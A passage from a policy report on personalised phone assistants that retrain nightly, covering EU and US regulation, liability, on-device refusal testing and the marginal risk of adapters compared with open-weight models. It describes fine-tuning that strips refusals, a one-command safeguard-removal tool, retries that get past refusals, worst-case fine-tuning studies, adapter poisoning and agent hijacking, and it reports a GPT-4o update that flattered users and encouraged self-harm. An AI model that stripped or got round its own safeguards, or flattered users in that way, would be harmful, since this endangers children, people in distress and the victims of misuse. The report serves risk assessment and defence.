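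Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider predetermined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) shows how uncertain the boundary is. CERRE is a European think tank, and Apple and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the project. In one example, an HR department routinely retrains a hiring system on the past year's applications, which may slightly change its performance for different demographic groups. Whether the change is substantial depends heavily on what the original assessment covered. CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment.

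A code of eight numbers, each confined to a tested interval, fits the exception much better than freely trained weights, which can produce almost any behaviour. If a manufacturer could declare that the adapter may change in any way the recruiter's data require, the exception would be meaningless.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed version of the same idea. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, first finalised in December 2024, lets a maker include future changes in its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. The guidance allows for changes that differ between devices, for example to suit the patients of one clinic, as well as changes that are the same everywhere. A plan has three parts, which the recruiting assistant could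 copy:

| Part | What the maker explains | Possible content for the recruiting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, including whether they are automatic and whether they differ between devices | Eight numbers that each phone updates nightly within fixed limits |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and update procedure | The decisions the phone learns from, the bias and refusal tests, and a rollback after any failure |
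| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | The worst results found anywhere in the range |

The precedent suggests that a regulator can approve a range of behaviour without examining every device. But a medical device often has a clear standard to meet, such as a confirmed diagnosis, while refusals have none as clear. A maker can also specify a good test that a particular phone fails to run.

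Approval in advance can also miss effects on other systems. In another CERRE example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates patients' surgical risk, and its vendor updates it under a plan declared in advance. The update improves its accuracy but changes what a high score means, so a ward alarm that uses the scores may perform worse even though nobody has changed the alarm. A personalised assistant that passes its summaries or rankings to other apps could cause the same problem.

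### Who answers for a personally adapted model

The owner chose the data and the manufacturer supplied everything else, so either could in principle be responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a category that includes most large language models, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

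A personal adapter comes nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If the manufacturer trained its three-billion-parameter base model on ten trillion tokens, the total would be

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations

and a third of that is 6 × 10²². One night's training on 40 records of 1,000 tokens takes at most about 7.2 × 10¹⁴ operations. The owner would pass the threshold after 83 million nights, or about 228,000 years. An app company that trained one shared adapter this way on a million phones would pass it in 83 nights.

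The threshold is a sensible way to decide who has to write a model's documentation, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the model's behaviour has changed, because a short LoRA run can remove most of a model's refusals. In any case, someone who adapts an assistant for private use doesn't release it, and the AI Act exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes. The manufacturer remains the provider of the assistant it sold.

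Responsibility can shift when the owner uses a general assistant for work. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a recruiter who turns the assistant into a tool for ranking applicants may become the provider of a new high-risk system. Under the EU's 2026 amendment to the article, the manufacturer would then stop being the provider of that system, but would have to give the recruiter documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing. The manufacturer has no such duty if it clearly specified that its assistant must not be turned into a high-risk system.

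This works badly for personal adapters, because the manufacturer knows how the base model fails but not how the adapter does, and the recruiter who has the adapter probably doesn't know how to test it.

Regulators may face the same gap. The amendments give the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office can order companies to provide access to their systems and retain relevant data. The manufacturer could hand over the base model, the training code and its test results, but it can't retain adapters it never had. It is also unclear whether the AI Office would supervise a phone's built-in assistant, because the office's authority excludes systems related to certain regulated products, including radio equipment.

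Someone harmed by an assistant may have a better claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and its ability to keep learning after release is relevant to whether it is defective. The preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A developer that argued it had not seen the adapter would therefore have a weak defence. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some property and data losses, so a person whose partner used the assistant to stalk them might have a claim.

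### Reporting incidents that the developer never sees

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 500 times as many as in the example above. The RAISE Act targets models of similar scale. Neither law is likely to cover the overnight assistant, though both could cover a company that trained personal adapters for a frontier model inside server enclaves, where the company wouldn't see the adapters either.

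SB 53 limits critical safety incidents to serious events, such as a death or injury resulting from unauthorised changes to a model's weights, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. If a personalised assistant helps one person track a partner's phone, this will usually not count as a critical safety incident.

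When an incident does qualify, California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours. New York's 72-hour deadline also depends on the developer having reason to think an incident happened. A developer that never finds out may never have to report anything, which rewards ignorance to some extent. California limits this by requiring large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents, and a company that had arranged not to see any would have little to publish.

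A developer that can't see any adapters can still pass on complaints, news stories, police enquiries and a sudden rise in failed refusal tests. It could also add a button that lets an owner send in a bad answer and the adapter that produced it. But a person tracked by an ex-partner wouldn't have that button, and may not know that an assistant was involved. California has to provide a way for the public to report critical incidents, but the developer would need its own channel for people who aren't its customers to report smaller harms.

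### The argument over scanning private content

Even if all these laws allowed a phone to check its owner's data, people could reasonably object. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the best-known objection. The paper is about client-side scanning, in which software searches the content on a person's device and alerts someone else if it finds a target. Apple had just announced a plan to check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage for known images of child abuse. It abandoned the plan in 2022.

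The paper argues that encryption loses much of its purpose if software reads everything before encrypting it. Scanning replaces searches of suspects with a search of everyone. Once the software is on every phone, a government that wants to look for something else only has to demand a new list of targets, and users can't easily find out what is on the list. The scanner also gives attackers something new to exploit, and determined criminals can avoid it.

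How far this objection applies to the overnight assistant depends on what a check reads and where the result goes. It applies fairly well to the training-data filter, which reads private messages, although the filter need not send its findings to anyone. The refusal test reads only the manufacturer's prompts and the assistant's answers to them. If the phone restores an older adapter when the assistant fails the test, nobody outside learns anything about the owner.

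The worry about wider use is harder to dismiss. A government could order the manufacturer to add prompts about a banned political party and to roll back any adapter that lets the model discuss it. The test would then be a tool of censorship, even though nothing would leave the phone. Publishing the prompts would make such a change much easier to notice. It would also help owners cheat on the test, but that doesn't matter for accidental drift, which owners aren't trying to hide.

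The first argument for checking is that it could protect people other than the owner. Someone whose partner uses an assistant to track their movements gained nothing from the personalization and had no say in it. An owner's reasonable claim to private messages doesn't obviously entitle them to a product that helps them harm others. This argument is weaker in practice, because an owner who wants such help can disable the check or use another model.

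Some owners lose the safeguards without choosing to. They personalized an assistant to write better emails, and it might now, for example, give their child dangerous instructions. For these owners, a local test of whether the assistant still refuses harmful requests is closer to a virus scanner than to surveillance, and they would probably want it turned on.

This makes a good case for a refusal test that is on by default, uses published prompts and keeps its results on the phone. The case for reporting individual owners is much weaker, because reports would expose everyone to the dangers that Abelson and colleagues describe, and the owners most worth reporting would be the most likely to send false results.

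## How much risk is added beyond open-weight models

A phone owner who wants an assistant without refusals can download an open-weight model, which anyone may copy and change, and run it at home instead of defeating the phone's checks. To judge how much the phone's safeguards are worth, the manufacturer therefore needs to know how much harm personalization adds beyond what would happen anyway with open-weight models.

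In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call the risk added beyond existing technology the marginal risk. They compared the misuse risk of open-weight models with that of closed models and older technology such as web search. For personal adapters, the baseline also includes open-weight models, because people already have them.

Suppose n people suffer some harm through personalised assistants, and a share s of them would have suffered it anyway. The added harm is

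n(1 − s)

The added risk could be small for deliberate misuse and still be substantial overall, as an example with invented numbers shows. If owners used retrained assistants to stalk 1,000 people, and 95% of those owners would have managed just as well with a downloaded model, personalization added 50 cases. Accidental drift could add more. If it leaves 20,000 phones with adapters that no longer refuse harmful requests, and 1% of those phones give a harmful answer that someone acts on, that makes 200 cases. Nearly all would be additional, because the people involved weren't looking for an unrestricted model.

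### Six steps for a phone assistant

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps. For an owner who retrains the assistant to help track a partner's phone, they would go roughly like this:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here it is one person with a phone and probably no training in machine learning.
2. Describe the existing risk. Stalkers already have web search, tracking apps and open-weight models.
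3. Describe the existing defences, such as stalking laws and phones' alerts about unknown trackers. These work the same way whichever model gave the advice.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The assistant would have to give help that is better, cheaper or easier to get.
5. Ask how easily anyone could defend against the addition. The manufacturer can limit what an adapter may express or test refusals on the phone, and it can do neither for a downloaded model.
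6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that open-weight models will remain easy to get.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier misuse studies and found that six had left at least one step incomplete. In their own two worked examples, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images, which people had long made with Photoshop, because fine-tuned models let non-experts make them of specific people. So a much easier method can add risk even when an older one exists.

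These judgments can also go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had used open-weight models to find software flaws automatically. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026 describes how the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

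### What anyone can already download

One reason to think personal adapters add little risk is that models without safeguards are already easy to get. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Between January 2024 and March 2026, people published 3,471 original models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, plus 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. About 41% of the entries had three to eight billion parameters, roughly the size of a phone assistant.

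Removing a model's safeguards used to take some knowledge of how the model works inside. In November 2025, a tool called Heretic reduced the process to a single command, and the number of new original models with safeguards removed rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Most people don't need even that much skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to download.

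Some open-weight models have such weak safeguards that users hardly need to remove them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeat attempts overcame the refusal. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, helped with attacks without objecting.

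The best open-weight models are also only months behind the best closed ones, while phone models are much further behind. In *Pocket Power*, the investor Tunguz (2026) says phone models reached GPT-4o's ability 23 months after its release, a rough figure apparently based on one coding test.

| Work | Model | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
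| AISI, July 2026 | Best open-weight models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that run on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 | 6–12 months |
| Tunguz, April 2026 | A model that runs on a phone | 23 months |

The gaming-card figure is probably the fairest baseline for someone working at home, since the largest open-weight models need far more hardware. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models for benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. Even if it is much longer, a determined owner can get a more capable model by using a gaming computer than by retraining a phone assistant, so the added risk from that owner is very likely low.

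The evidence is weaker for less determined people, because 10a Labs counted repositories and apps rather than users. It found 1,643 apps on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend these models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Growth in new apps sped up in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared and around the time that Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command, matured. 10a Labs concludes that use depends more on ease of access than on how many models exist.

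That finding counts against the argument that personal adapters are harmless because people can already download open-weight models. An assistant already on the phone is easier to access than a model on Ollama, so it might attract people who would never set up another model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards.

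### Worst-case fine-tuning

To measure the added risk of deliberate misuse, a developer can make the most dangerous version of its model that it can and compare it with what people already have. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imitated an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget and OpenAI's own training methods. They worked in three stages:

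1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability.
2. They trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, it practised on specialist questions with a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 hacking puzzles.
3. They compared the results with existing open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

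The biology results show why testing only the released version isn't enough. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%. On the other internal biology tests, it did worse than o3 on all but one, where it was one point ahead. In outside tests, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. Retraining hardly improved its hacking ability, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

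According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group agreed the retrained model had not reached the High level. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. That error is at least on the cautious side. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises a harder objection, that OpenAI measured against a baseline that keeps changing, using an internal framework and without outside oversight.

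Comparing each new release only with existing models can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If each release is 5% more dangerous than the best model already available, every developer can call its own contribution small, but ten releases raise the danger by 63%. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. For the same reason, a phone maker shouldn't justify a dangerous model by pointing out that existing open-weight models are just as dangerous.

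Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. The AI company Thinking Machines has since described one for its Inkling models in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It reported that versions trained to comply with harmful requests remained comparable to existing open-weight models on biological, chemical and hacking tasks. The company also considered whether Inkling might make existing abilities easier to use, which is closer to the concern about a built-in assistant.

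In a framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues recommend comparing every release with existing tools and proprietary models. They say most evaluations still don't do this systematically. Their source for this is from January 2025, before the tests of gpt-oss and Inkling, but those two examples don't show that such comparisons have become general practice. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, makes the open-weight GLM models, so it has an interest in how people measure the risk of such models.

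Tse and colleagues also propose that developers repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the training method or the tools a model can use. By that standard, a personal adapter could need retesting every night.

The manufacturer could run its own worst-case study before release. It would train the least safe adapter it could for its three-billion-parameter model, remove the safeguards from some open-weight models of similar size, and compare how much each helps with stalking or fraud. This study would be far cheaper than the gpt-oss study. It would measure the added risk from deliberate misuse fairly directly, but not harm to people who weren't trying to misuse anything.

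### People who never wanted an unrestricted model

When an assistant loses its refusals, some of its users would otherwise have had the same assistant with its refusals intact, not a stripped model from Hugging Face. These users include a child who borrows a parent's phone, an owner in distress, and an owner who only wanted better emails. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, so their framework doesn't cover these people. Tse and colleagues list the unintended loss of safeguards as a risk, but under accidents, separately from misuse.

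Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but any estimate here of how often this would hurt a child or a person in distress rests on reasoning rather than data. A related failure has occurred in a mass-market model, however. Casper and colleagues recount that after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

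An adapter trained on the answers its owner likes could plausibly become just as flattering. But outside testers wouldn't have a copy, and each adapter might fail differently, so people might not notice a pattern. If the manufacturer learned of the problem from complaints or private statistics, it could switch off every personal adapter with a software update.

Thinking Machines had an outside firm, Handshake AI, test how Inkling handles conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. The company reports that across its outside tests, Inkling's safeguards weren't meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models. That comparison makes sense for deciding whether to publish weights, but a parent judging a phone assistant would compare it with the one the manufacturer advertised.

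### Stronger models and access to accounts

The argument from open-weight models also fails if the base model is more capable than any of them. A company might personalise its strongest closed model inside a server enclave because the model is too large to run on a phone. An adapter that removed the model's refusals would then give the adapter's owner capabilities not available from any open-weight model.

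The capability gap between open-weight and closed models is well documented. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to a closed model released about six months earlier. In its full assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. We can only infer what an adapter would unlock, but the inference is fairly safe because attackers in TamperBench weakened the safeguards of every model tested.

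Open-weight models catch up with each closed model within months, but a company that keeps upgrading its base model would stay ahead of them. The company could reduce the added risk by using a server to enforce a filter outside the personalised part, so that the phone's owner can't remove it.

A downloaded model can explain how to steal from someone, but an assistant that reads messages and makes payments might be able to carry out the theft. The phone's owner gains little from this ability, because they already control their accounts and could connect another model to them. A jealous partner or a stranger who poisons the training data gains more, because the assistant can use accounts that they can't.

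This argument is based on what such an assistant can do, not on measurements. In related tests of base models, CAISI, for example, found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an assistant's actions. Personal training might weaken that robustness, as it weakens refusals. Either way, requiring the owner to confirm every payment would help, provided the adapter can't switch that requirement off.

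### Adapters and updates that spread

One skilled owner could also train an adapter without refusals and give it to others. Evidence from whole models suggests such files spread well. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original model stripped of its refusals. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or about nine each, and removing an original doesn't remove its copies.

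People who install such an adapter could have downloaded a whole model instead, but the adapter might be a 35-megabyte file that works with an assistant that they already know and that already has their messages. This convenience might draw in many more people, which is a guess, but a reasonable one given the growth of apps around Ollama. The manufacturer can prevent most casual sharing if each phone accepts only adapters trained on that phone.

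Simulations with large shares of hostile clients showed that federated training can spread harm to people who didn't install anything. The availability of open-weight models doesn't justify this harm, because the affected users wanted the ordinary assistant. But this is the easiest of these risks to control, since the developer can test and repair the shared model before sending it out.

### Added risk by user and model

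The table compares a small phone model, with and without access to accounts, and a closed model stronger than any open-weight one. "Likely low" means the person could get similar help elsewhere. "Likely real" means that without personalization the person would have had a safer assistant or less capable help. "Unmeasured" means there are arguments on both sides and none of the studies above gives a figure. Most entries are judgments, and even a "likely real" risk may be small.

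| Person | Small phone model that only answers | Small phone model with access to accounts | Closed model stronger than open ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner determined to remove the safeguards | Likely low | Likely low | Likely real |
| Owner who would misuse the assistant but not set up another model | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Likely real |
| Owner who only wanted better emails | Likely real | Likely real | Likely real |
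| Child or person in distress | Likely real | Likely real | Likely real |
| Jealous partner or stranger who tampers with the adapter | Unmeasured | Likely real | Likely real if it can use accounts, otherwise unmeasured |
| User who receives a shared federated model | Likely low if the developer tests and repairs it, otherwise likely real | Same, but with more at stake | Same, but with more at stake |
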